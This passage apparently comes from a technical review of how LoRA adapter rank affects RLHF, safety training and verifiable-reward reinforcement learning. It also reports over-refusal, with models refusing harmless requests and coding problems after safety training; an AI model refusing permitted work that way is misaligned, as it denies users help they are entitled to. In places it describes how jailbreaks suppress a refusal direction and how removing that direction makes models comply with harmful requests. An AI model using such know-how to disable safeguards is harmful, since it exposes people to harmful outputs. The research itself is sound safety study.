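| Summary quality | 0.411 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.398 | 0.372 |
| Support in the source | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.876 |

Rank 8 did best and full fine-tuning did worst on both measures. The differences between ranks could be noise, since each quality score is based on 500 conversations and could have a standard error of up to 2.2 points. But ranks above 8 showed no sign of a benefit, even on the model that had fallen furthest short of full fine-tuning in reward on Reddit posts. Full fine-tuning may have overfitted the reward model here, but this is a guess without the rewards for these runs.

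### PPO at rank 8

In 2023, Sun and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices to train LLaMA 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. They did not vary the rank, but their experiments show how much a rank-8 adapter can do and how much its performance depends on other settings. The supervised starting model and the reward model came from AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for such experiments, and had been made with full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

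The starting model had a win rate of 37.0% against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. PPO with LoRA raised it to 47.5%. AlpacaFarm's PPO model, trained with full fine-tuning, scored 46.7%. The 0.8-point difference is well within the standard error for 805 prompts, so the two models are about equally good.

The comparison was not fully controlled. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning, so they used the public model, which had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps. They trained their own model for 100 steps because its win rate kept rising until about then. The difference in length is less of a problem because AlpacaFarm's developers had also chosen their stopping point by win rate, but a rerun with the same code might still have scored a few points higher or lower.

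Removing the KL penalty did no harm. The win rate was 48.2% without it and 49.8% with a penalty based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a different measure of drift. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA itself limits the policy's drift because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. They could not test this, which would require removing the penalty from a full fine-tuning run as well.

The drift measurements suggest that a low-rank adapter restrains the policy only to a limited extent. By step 180, the policy trained without a penalty had drifted six times as far from the reference model, in KL divergence, as the one trained with the standard penalty. Across the runs, win rates were highest at a moderate drift, around 0.05 to 0.12 per token, and fell beyond that. A rank-8 adapter could therefore move the policy past the point where further change helped. These policies were not limited by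 how much they could change, though a higher rank might have allowed a better kind of change.

LoRA also seemed to preserve factual accuracy better. Sun and colleagues asked the models for short biographies of 183 people and checked each factual claim. The share of supported claims was 39.7% for the starting model, 39.4% after PPO with LoRA, and 34.5% for AlpacaFarm's PPO model. Part of the difference may come from length, since AlpacaFarm's model made 37 claims per biography and the LoRA model made 27. But length probably doesn't explain all of it, because the LoRA model trained without a KL penalty made 34 claims per biography, and 38.4% were supported.

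The choice of α mattered far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Lowering α from 64 to 1, which was the default in the code that Sun and colleagues used, cut the scaling factor from 8 to 0.125. This lost about 6 points, more than half of the 10.5 points that PPO had added. A rank-8 adapter can represent the same weight changes at either setting, because larger entries in B and A can make up for a smaller factor. The adapter with α at 1 probably had not changed enough in the available training time. Anyone who tried only that setting could easily have concluded that rank 8 was too low for RLHF.

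### Newer experiments

There are few sweeps of this kind from 2025 and 2026. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a LoRA survey, still relies on the experiments of Sun and colleagues to describe LoRA in RLHF. Recent rank sweeps in reinforcement learning, such as those in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) and *Structure Over Scale* (2026), mostly use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. Experiments with learned rewards often use a single rank. For example, *ODRPO* (2026) trained a policy on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, only at rank 32.

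The nearest thing to a new reward-model sweep is in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026). Its subject is text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, trained so that their similarity reflects people's preferences. The loss was the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models. Average accuracy over 11 test sets was:

| Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
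| 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

The study attributes the drop at rank 64 to overfitting, since there were only 750 training examples and 46 training steps. The learning rate may also have been too high for that rank. α was always three times the rank, so the scaling factor stayed at 3, and all other settings stayed at the values selected for the main model, which apparently used rank 16. With a constant scaling factor, the rank-64 adapter would have started learning faster than the rank-16 one, so a learning rate that suited rank 16 could have been too high for rank 64. The study used only one seed, so the differences among the lower ranks are weak evidence of an effect of rank.

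*LinEAS* (2025) compared policies trained with LoRA ranks 2, 4 and 8. The paper proposes making a model less toxic by adjusting its internal activations, and it used PPO with LoRA as a comparison, with rewards from a toxicity classifier. Rank 2 gave the best results both with 32 training samples and with 1,024. If all three ranks were equally good, rank 2 would come out best both times by chance one time in nine, so this is only mild evidence that a very low rank is enough for that task.

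Two other studies compared a single rank with full fine-tuning and got opposite results. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained PaLM 2 to answer questions on controversial topics neutrally. They had only 300 rated examples and used rank-4 adapters for both the reward model and the policy. On topics outside the training data, a judge model rated 99.3% of the LoRA policy's answers as neutral, against 95.0% for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned policy did worse on new topics than on familiar ones, a sign of overfitting, while the LoRA policy did about equally well on both. Full fine-tuning also ran for 8,000 reinforcement learning steps and LoRA for 2,000, which may have contributed. Supervised training beforehand made a bigger difference than either the fine-tuning method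 or the number of steps, as the rank-4 policy reached only 84.3% without it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that full fine-tuning did better than LoRA with rank-32 adapters on both the attention and MLP matrices. The rewards came from language models that graded answers against a list of criteria. Three versions of the reward gave scores of 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with full fine-tuning, but all three gave 0.295 with LoRA. The paper suggests that the adapter's capacity limited the LoRA results. If so, this would be the clearest case of an RLHF-style policy needing a rank above 32.

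Too little training could also explain this result. Both methods had the same compute budget, and a policy that had barely moved from its starting point would score about the same whichever reward it was trained on. The LoRA policies' answers were also only a quarter to a half as long as those from full fine-tuning, and a short answer has less room to meet a long list of criteria. The study did not vary the rank, so it cannot show whether a higher rank would have closed the gap.

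## At what rank do safety metrics stop improving?

The answer depends on the safety metric. For refusing plainly harmful requests, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no improvement above rank 1. On agent tasks, where a safe model often has to act carefully instead of refusing, rank 64 gave about the same results as rank 16, but the experiment included no lower rank. Rank had a slight effect on resistance to jailbreaks, and the best rank may depend on model size. There is much less evidence about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Results from preference training are also mixed. Google's RLHF policies became slightly less harmless from rank 1 to rank 16, while DPO models that learned to refuse off-task requests improved as rank increased.

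### Refusing harmful requests

Xue and Mirzasoleiman worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason often makes it less safe, and further safety training can then make it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. For safety training, they used supervised training, not DPO. Each example in their dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs a harmful request with a one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal, with no rejected answer for comparison.

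Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with LoRA adapters of rank 1, 4, 8 and 64 on the MLP matrices only. The LoRA runs lasted ten epochs and full fine-tuning lasted five. They plot the scores by rank but don't give exact figures. Ranks 1, 4 and 8 performed very similarly. Rank 64 was noticeably less safe and did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64 but reduced reasoning accuracy.

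They also saved a checkpoint after every epoch and plotted its reasoning score against its safety score. They then compared each rank's Pareto frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both scores. Rank 1 had the best frontier on AIME, a mathematics competition, and nearly the best on GPQA.

The order of the three lowest ranks means little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the models answered each one eight times, so chance variation in the answers alone gives a standard error of up to 3.2 points per score. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores also favors those that scored well by chance. But this noise does not weaken the case for rank 1, since no higher rank showed a clear advantage. On this evidence, refusal of plainly harmful requests stops improving at rank 1.

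The drop at rank 64 is harder to explain, because extra capacity alone cannot make a model less safe. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that optimization is more difficult at intermediate ranks. They kept α at 16 and the learning rate at 0.00005 for every rank, so the scaling factor fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, and the larger adapter may have learned more slowly. But if the adapter had changed too little, the model should have kept more of its reasoning ability. The rank-64 model lost some of that as well, so slow learning is at most part of the explanation.

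The safety tax of full fine-tuning is real, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison with LoRA probably exaggerates it, because they used the same learning rate for both. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that full fine-tuning at a high rate makes a model lose earlier skills, and chose 0.000001, a fiftieth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate. Even at that rate, full fine-tuning on refusals alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score from 71.2 to 60.4. LoRA lowered it only to 70.2.

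### Does one direction mean rank 1?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect their result to earlier evidence that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) finds this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction at every layer made chat models comply with harmful requests they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

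A rank-1 change to every weight matrix that writes to the activations removes the refusal direction from them completely. Let v be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Replacing a weight matrix W with W − vvᵀW removes the part of its output along v, and the subtracted matrix, vvᵀW, has rank 1.

To learn when to refuse, a model also has to recognise which requests are harmful. A rank-1 adapter can teach this if the model already has a suitable feature for harmfulness, by reading that feature from the input and writing along the refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. If refusal training mostly connects existing features, a very small adapter should be enough.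 This argument would not cover a safety rule that requires distinctions the model has not yet learned.

Rank-1 adapters on every matrix can also change the model along many directions in total. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers with three MLP matrices each, so the rank-1 run trained 144 separate adapters, with about 2.7 million parameters in total. Each adapter could respond to a different feature and change its matrix's output along a different direction.

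Even one of these adapters can have effects in many directions, depending on its position. In this model, an MLP layer computes

D( s(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

where U, G and D are the up, gate and down projections, s is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Leaving out the scaling factor, a rank-1 change to U adds baᵀ to it, where b is a column and aᵀ a row. This changes the layer's output by

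(a·x) D( s(Gx) ⊙ b )

The direction of the change can vary with the input because s(Gx) does, whereas a rank-1 change to D always moves the output along the same line.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried rank-1 adapters on only one kind of projection. Adapting the up projection gave about as good a trade-off as adapting the whole MLP, and a better one on coding tests, but adapting the down projection did worse. A rank-1 adapter on the down projection writes along one fixed direction, so it should have worked well if that were all refusal training needed. Rank 1 may therefore be sufficient even if safety is not one-dimensional.

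Other measurements suggest that refusal involves a few directions. In every model tested, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds sets of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which any direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that their directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

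*LoX* (2025) tests the weights more directly by keeping only the strongest few directions in the weight changes from safety training and finding the smallest number that still gives an attack success rate of 0%. That number was 3 for most models and 6 for a Llama model trained on 65,600 examples. This is consistent with the rank-1 result, because an adapter limited to rank 1 from the start can learn to use its one direction better. The required number may also differ within a model, since *LSSF* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety after fine-tuning, finds that some weight matrices need more directions than others to retain their safety information.

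The rank of a finished weight change is a poor guide to how much rank the training needed. Mou and colleagues trained safety adapters of rank 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and each weight change used every available direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning spread its changes over many more directions, with a stable rank (a count that gives less weight to weak directions) of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Training evidently uses more directions when they are available, even when rank 1 is enough for the task.

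### Safe behavior in agents

Refusal is only part of safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks for agents using simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much, and the safe response is to ask rather than guess. In another, the user asks the agent to send firefighters to a fire, and refusing could be one of the most dangerous responses. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

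Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using pairs in which one attempt had scored much higher than the other. Some runs trained for safety, some for helpfulness, and others for both, either together or one after the other. With two values of β, two evaluators and three random seeds, there were 240 training configurations at each of ranks 16 and 64. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and scored each model's test results with the evaluator that had not scored its training data.

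At rank 16 and β = 0.05, safety training raised the average safety score from 1.35 to 2.39 and lowered helpfulness from 2.22 to 1.48. Plaut mainly wanted to know how much of the safety gain would survive later training for helpfulness. Plaut's measure, persistence, is the safety score of a model trained for safety and then helpfulness, rescaled so that 0 is the score of a model trained only for helpfulness and 1 is the score of a model trained only for safety.

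| Model | β = 0.05, rank 16 | β = 0.05, rank 64 | β = 0.1, rank 16 | β = 0.1, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Plaut calls the results at the two ranks roughly the same, and the table supports this. Persistence was higher at rank 64 in three of the eight comparisons, lower in four, and tied in one. Average persistence fell with rank at β = 0.05 and rose at β = 0.1, but the 95% intervals overlap in both cases. The largest difference, for NeMo at β = 0.1, is about 2.4 standard errors if the two results are independent, which is weak evidence of an effect when it is one of eight comparisons.

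But persistence is a ratio, so it could stay the same even if one rank made the models safer overall. Plaut lists the individual safety scores for rank 16, but shows the rank-64 scores only in plots. The ratio can also be unstable. When Plaut measured how much helpfulness survived later safety training, Qwen at rank 64 and β = 0.1 had a persistence of −1.32, with an interval from −10.40 to −0.24. An interval this wide suggests that the gap in the denominator was close to zero.

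The trade-off between safety and helpfulness was also similar at both ranks. Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation at rank 16 and 75% at rank 64. The training data included attempts by models that did well on both, such as GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with one of the evaluators. Raising the rank from 16 to 64 apparently did not help the trained models learn to do both.

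DPO may have just made the agents more cautious, which would fit the straight line and might need very little rank. Learning when to gather information and then act could need more. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it included no rank below 16. It also didn't include full fine-tuning, which required more memory than Plaut had. Plaut cites Thinking Machines as saying that rank 64 is nearly as good as full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines' experiments did not cover DPO on agent tasks. Both ranks used the same α (32) and the same learning rate (0.00005). Of the two ranks tested, 16 was enough, and the true saturation rank could well be lower.

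### Jailbreaks

A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when an attacker hides it in a story or adds a misleading instruction. Mou and colleagues trained models on about 4,000 such prompts, covering 15 types of attack, and tested them on other sets of jailbreaks. In supervised refusal training, they found that rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the safety gain, and very low ranks caused a larger loss of general ability. They used rank 8 by default, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best at rank 16, and they concluded that larger models need higher ranks.

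That conclusion conflicts with the success of rank 1 on another 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Harder test prompts or the training settings could explain the difference. Mou and colleagues kept α at 16 and used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA. With a constant α, higher-rank adapters may fall behind after the early steps, when their rank-1 components no longer all push the output in the same direction. An adapter that changed the model less would improve safety less and do less damage to other abilities, which is the pattern Mou and colleagues found at high ranks.

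Their comparison with full fine-tuning is another way to look for a capacity limit. The table shows attack success rates (%) on WildJailbreak for models trained only on safety data.

| Model | Before training | Refusal training, LoRA | Refusal training, full | DPO, LoRA | DPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 7.80 | 0.05 | 29.40 | 15.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 11.15 | 6.45 |
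| Mistral 7B | 56.70 | 7.15 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55 | 6.10 | 0.10 | 17.40 | 12.05 |

The fully fine-tuned models resisted attacks better in every case. The attack success rates are all multiples of 0.05%, so there were probably 2,000 prompts, enough to rule out the choice of prompts as the cause of the larger gaps. But full fine-tuning badly damaged some models. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 6.55 to 2.04 after full DPO. Mou and colleagues also found that many of the models trained on safety data alone refused harmless instructions, and a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%.

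Full fine-tuning with DPO left Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench score almost unchanged, so damage to the model does not explain the DPO gap. Too low a rank is also an unlikely cause. Refusal training with LoRA reduced the same model's attack success rate to 7.80%, with almost no change on MT-Bench. If both LoRA runs used the default rank of 8, an adapter of that size could make the model far more resistant to attacks than DPO with LoRA did. The DPO adapter may have needed more training or a higher learning rate.

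Resisting a wider range of attacks may still need more capacity. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that jailbreaks often succeed by suppressing one refusal direction. Its method finds that direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats these steps up to ten times, keeping the earlier directions blocked, so the model learns several independent ways to refuse. In a version of Llama3-8B trained this way, blocking all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%.

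Most of their experiments used full fine-tuning, but they also tried LoRA at rank 128 on all linear layers of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Average attack success over four kinds of jailbreak stayed within about 0.6 points of full fine-tuning, so an adapter can learn this more demanding kind of refusal. Since they tried only rank 128, it is unclear whether a much smaller adapter would also work.

### Over-refusal

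A falling attack success rate can hide a rise in over-refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an example with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter's weight changes after training to restore safety. On a Llama model, SafeLoRA lowered average attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%.

The same problem can affect a rank sweep. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, but pushing a model's activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Models trained at two ranks might therefore have different attack success rates only because one refuses more readily. Over-refusal can also lower reasoning scores. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that their fully fine-tuned model often refused to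 answer coding problems, so part of its safety tax was over-refusal rather than lost skill.

Coalson and Hong measured over-refusal directly and found less of it with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Llama3-8B answered 97.2% of harmless prompts after LoRA training and 95.2% after full fine-tuning, while Gemma2-9B answered 94.4% and 86.1%. These figures appear to be simple averages of two rates, one from 1,000 ordinary instructions and the other from 50 prompts that sound harmful but are not. If so, the LoRA version of Gemma answered at least seven more of those 50 prompts than the fully fine-tuned version, a gain of about two standard errors.

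Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters may limit unwanted side effects. If so, over-refusal could get worse as rank rises, and the best rank for avoiding it could be lower than the best rank for stopping jailbreaks. The difference between rank 128 and full fine-tuning could also come from the training settings, and this comparison cannot show what happens at ranks 1 to 64.

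## Is rank 1 enough for reinforcement learning?

Rank 1 is often enough when the rewards are verifiable. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters learned to solve mathematics problems as well as full fine-tuning, and argued that this kind of training supplies too little information to fill even the smallest LoRA adapter. In two later sweeps, rank 1 also matched full fine-tuning. It brought no improvement in another sweep, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), but that sweep used the same learning rate for every rank. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics with checked answers, so it is only indirect support for using a low rank in RLHF.

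### The experiments

Thinking Machines used a basic policy-gradient method. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Most of the later studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes advantages in much the same way.

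The first runs trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in these runs because their pretraining data had already improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment did train Qwen3-8B, using the bigger and harder DeepMath dataset and allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

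The reinforcement learning experiments, like the supervised ones, compared each rank at its own best learning rate. On GSM8K and MATH, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, within the noise of reinforcement learning. On DeepMath, the learning curves were almost identical across ranks, and so were the scores on AIME problems outside the training data. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, models began to write longer chains of thought, check their work and backtrack. Because the learning rate was tuned for each rank, poor tuning is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for higher ranks, but noise could have hidden a small one.

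*Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B base model with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. It used one learning rate for every rank and set α to 32.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 77.3 |

Three full fine-tuning runs with different seeds scored 77.3, 77.7 and 64.5, so the differences among ranks 1 to 32 mean little. The collapse at rank 128 is far too large to be seed noise, and a lack of capacity cannot explain it. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same base model, and *Structure Over Scale* acknowledges that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which training collapses. Someone who tested this recipe only at high rank could easily have concluded that LoRA does not work for reinforcement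 learning.

### The information argument

Thinking Machines had expected rank 1 to be enough because a model can learn little from each episode, which consists of one answer and its reward. In supervised training, the model can learn from every token of the target answer, and typical text carries about one bit per token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, so only the reward provides new information, and a reward that marks the answer right or wrong carries at most one bit.

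A pass-or-fail mark carries less information when the outcome is predictable. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, each mark carries 0.47 bits on average. If it never solves the problem, the marks carry no information and the model cannot learn from them.

The formal version starts from the gradient for one episode, G = S × Adv. Here Adv is the advantage, and S is the direction in weight space that would make the sampled answer more likely. S depends on the policy and the answer but not on the unknown reward function R. Given the training so far,

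I(G; R) ≤ I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), H is entropy and B is the number of values the advantage can take. The first step holds because multiplying S by Adv cannot create information that the two did not already contain. The model's size appears nowhere in the bound. Subtracting the group average adds no information either, since the average comes from the same marks.

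In the MATH runs, about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gave at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits each parameter can store by training adapters to memorize random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Rank-1 adapters on all the linear layers of two small Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the Llama adapter could hold about 6 million bits, roughly 19 times the maximum from the MATH runs.

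Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter to the same accuracy on three-digit addition using supervised training and GRPO. Supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. They also planted secret numbers in some of the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never earned a reward for it.

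Training on 320,000 marks can lead to at most 2^320,000 different outcomes, and a rank-1 adapter has more possible settings than that. But this does not prove that any of those settings produces a good policy, or that gradient descent would find one. A good policy could have a short description and still require a weight change that no rank-1 adapter can make.

### A worked example with preference data

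The same count applies to preference training. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone trains Llama-2-7B with DPO on 60,000 preference pairs, using a rank-1 adapter on two attention matrices per layer.

Each label records which of two answers is better, so it carries at most one bit, and the dataset's labels carry at most 60,000 bits in total. The adapter has about 524,000 parameters. Attention adapters store less per parameter than others. Tan and colleagues measured 0.53 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 2.27 for an MLP adapter of similar size. At 0.53 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 278,000 bits, more than four times the total in the labels, so rank 1 is ample by this count.

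The count does not show whether training can use that capacity. When Tan and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the same attention adapter stored nothing. Anyone who saw only that run would have thought the adapter was far too small.

The one-bit limit also covers only the choice between the two answers, not their text. In DPO, people or other models have often written both answers, so the policy can learn new things from their text. An adapter may use much of its capacity to learn the style or content of the preferred answers.

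In RLHF with a reward model, each answer gets a score on a continuous scale. If we round the scores to 256 levels, each can carry up to 8 bits. A run with 100,000 answers could then supply up to 800,000 bits, more than the lower estimate of what the adapter can hold.

The policy probably learns much less than that about human preferences. If the reward model was trained on the same 60,000 labels, its scores contain at most 60,000 bits about what those labelers preferred, no matter how many scores there are. But the scores also reflect the reward model's pretraining and its mistakes, and the policy can learn from both. The number of bits a policy takes from a learned reward is unknown, so the information argument cannot settle whether rank 1 is enough for RLHF.

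### A sweep in which rank 1 gained nothing

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The model had already been distilled from a larger reasoning model. The paper concludes that rank 1 is too small and recommends moderate ranks such as 16 and 32.

The published averages do not match the six benchmark scores printed beside them. The last row below gives the plain mean of those scores.

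| | Untrained | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 40.5 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| Mean of the six scores | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 38.8 |

The ranks fall in the same order in both rows, but the benefit of training differs. By the plain mean, full fine-tuning gained only 2.2 points, rank 32 gained nothing, and rank 1 lost about 2 points. Too little capacity would normally leave a model near its starting score rather than below it.

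The 3.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 16 is too large to come from chance variation in the sampled answers, which has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points. It could still come from the training seed. The paper does not report repeated runs for each rank, and in *Structure Over Scale*, changing only the seed shifted full fine-tuning scores by 13 points.

The study also did not retune the learning rate for each rank, and used 0.00001 for all four. A separate test compared that learning rate with two lower ones, but no run used a higher one. Rank 1 may have done badly because the learning rate did not suit it.

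Limited storage in the adapter does not explain the result either. Training lasted 1,024 steps with a batch size of 128. Even if each batch contained 128 problems with eight answers apiece, the marks carried at most 1.05 million bits. Tan and colleagues count 1.15 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of a Qwen model of the same size. Those parameters could store about 2.3 million bits. If rank 1 caused the result, the limit was the adapter's shape or the difficulty of training it.

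*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) also found an advantage for high ranks, though not in every model. It compared ranks 8, 64 and 256 by training five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO for less than 24 hours on one GPU. The models learned little at rank 8, while some clearly improved at rank 256. DeepScaleR-1.5B, for example, went from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. But rank 256 made two other models much worse, including one already specialized in mathematics.

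Some of these runs had fewer than 300 updates, so they measure an adapter's learning speed more than its capacity. A rank-8 adapter has eight times the parameters of a rank-1 adapter, and nothing in the information argument suggests it would reach its capacity in so short a run. Speed may still matter more to someone with only one day of computing time.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below the size of a rank-1 adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

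W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the few strongest directions of W itself, and each P is a small fixed matrix of random numbers. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices can share them. In the main experiments, the method kept two directions per matrix, so the weight changes could have rank 2. TinyLoRA therefore tests how many trainable numbers are needed, not whether a rank below 1 would work, which would make no sense.

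Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged over three seeds, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference.

They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The scores for the untrained model and full fine-tuning come from an earlier study that used the same recipe.

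| Trained parameters | None | 13 | 196 | 100,352 | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. The 13 parameters take up 208 bits. The GSM8K runs graded 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, three passes, and four answers per problem in each pass), so the rewards could have provided up to 90,000 bits at one bit per answer. That limit is evidently very loose, since 208 bits were enough for most of the improvement.

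Some of the GSM8K gain may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model scored 76% in one set-up and 88.2% in the other, so differences in the prompt or the grading can change the score by about 12 points. A few parameters could plausibly teach a model to use the expected format or write longer solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and mainly has to change its style. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

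Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning also suggest that it changes them little. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found that training changed the model's preferred next token at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the original model had been uncertain. The new choice was nearly always among the original model's five most likely tokens. In the same study, rank-32 attention adapters were trained to imitate the finished models using only 100 problems, and they matched those models' accuracy. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only the strongest direction of the weight changes recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning.

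This explains the success of small adapters better than counting bits does. If training mostly makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it can already produce, a small adapter should be enough however many rewards the model receives. The explanation would not cover tasks the model cannot yet do.

### Rewards with more information

If the required rank depends on how much information the reward carries, more detailed rewards should require higher ranks. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with MATH problems and three kinds of reward. The outcome reward was a single score for the final answer. The process reward came from a learned model that scored each reasoning step. The distillation reward scored each token by how much more likely it was under a larger model than under the model being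 trained. Each figure below is the average accuracy of three runs, in percent.

| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 55.0 | 46.7 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Process (best checkpoint) | 46.7 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Distillation | 42.7 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

The untrained model scored 37.5%, so the rank-1 adapters learned something from all three rewards. Scores did not improve steadily with rank under any reward. With only 100 test problems, each run's score has a standard error of about 5 points. All LoRA runs used the same learning rate.

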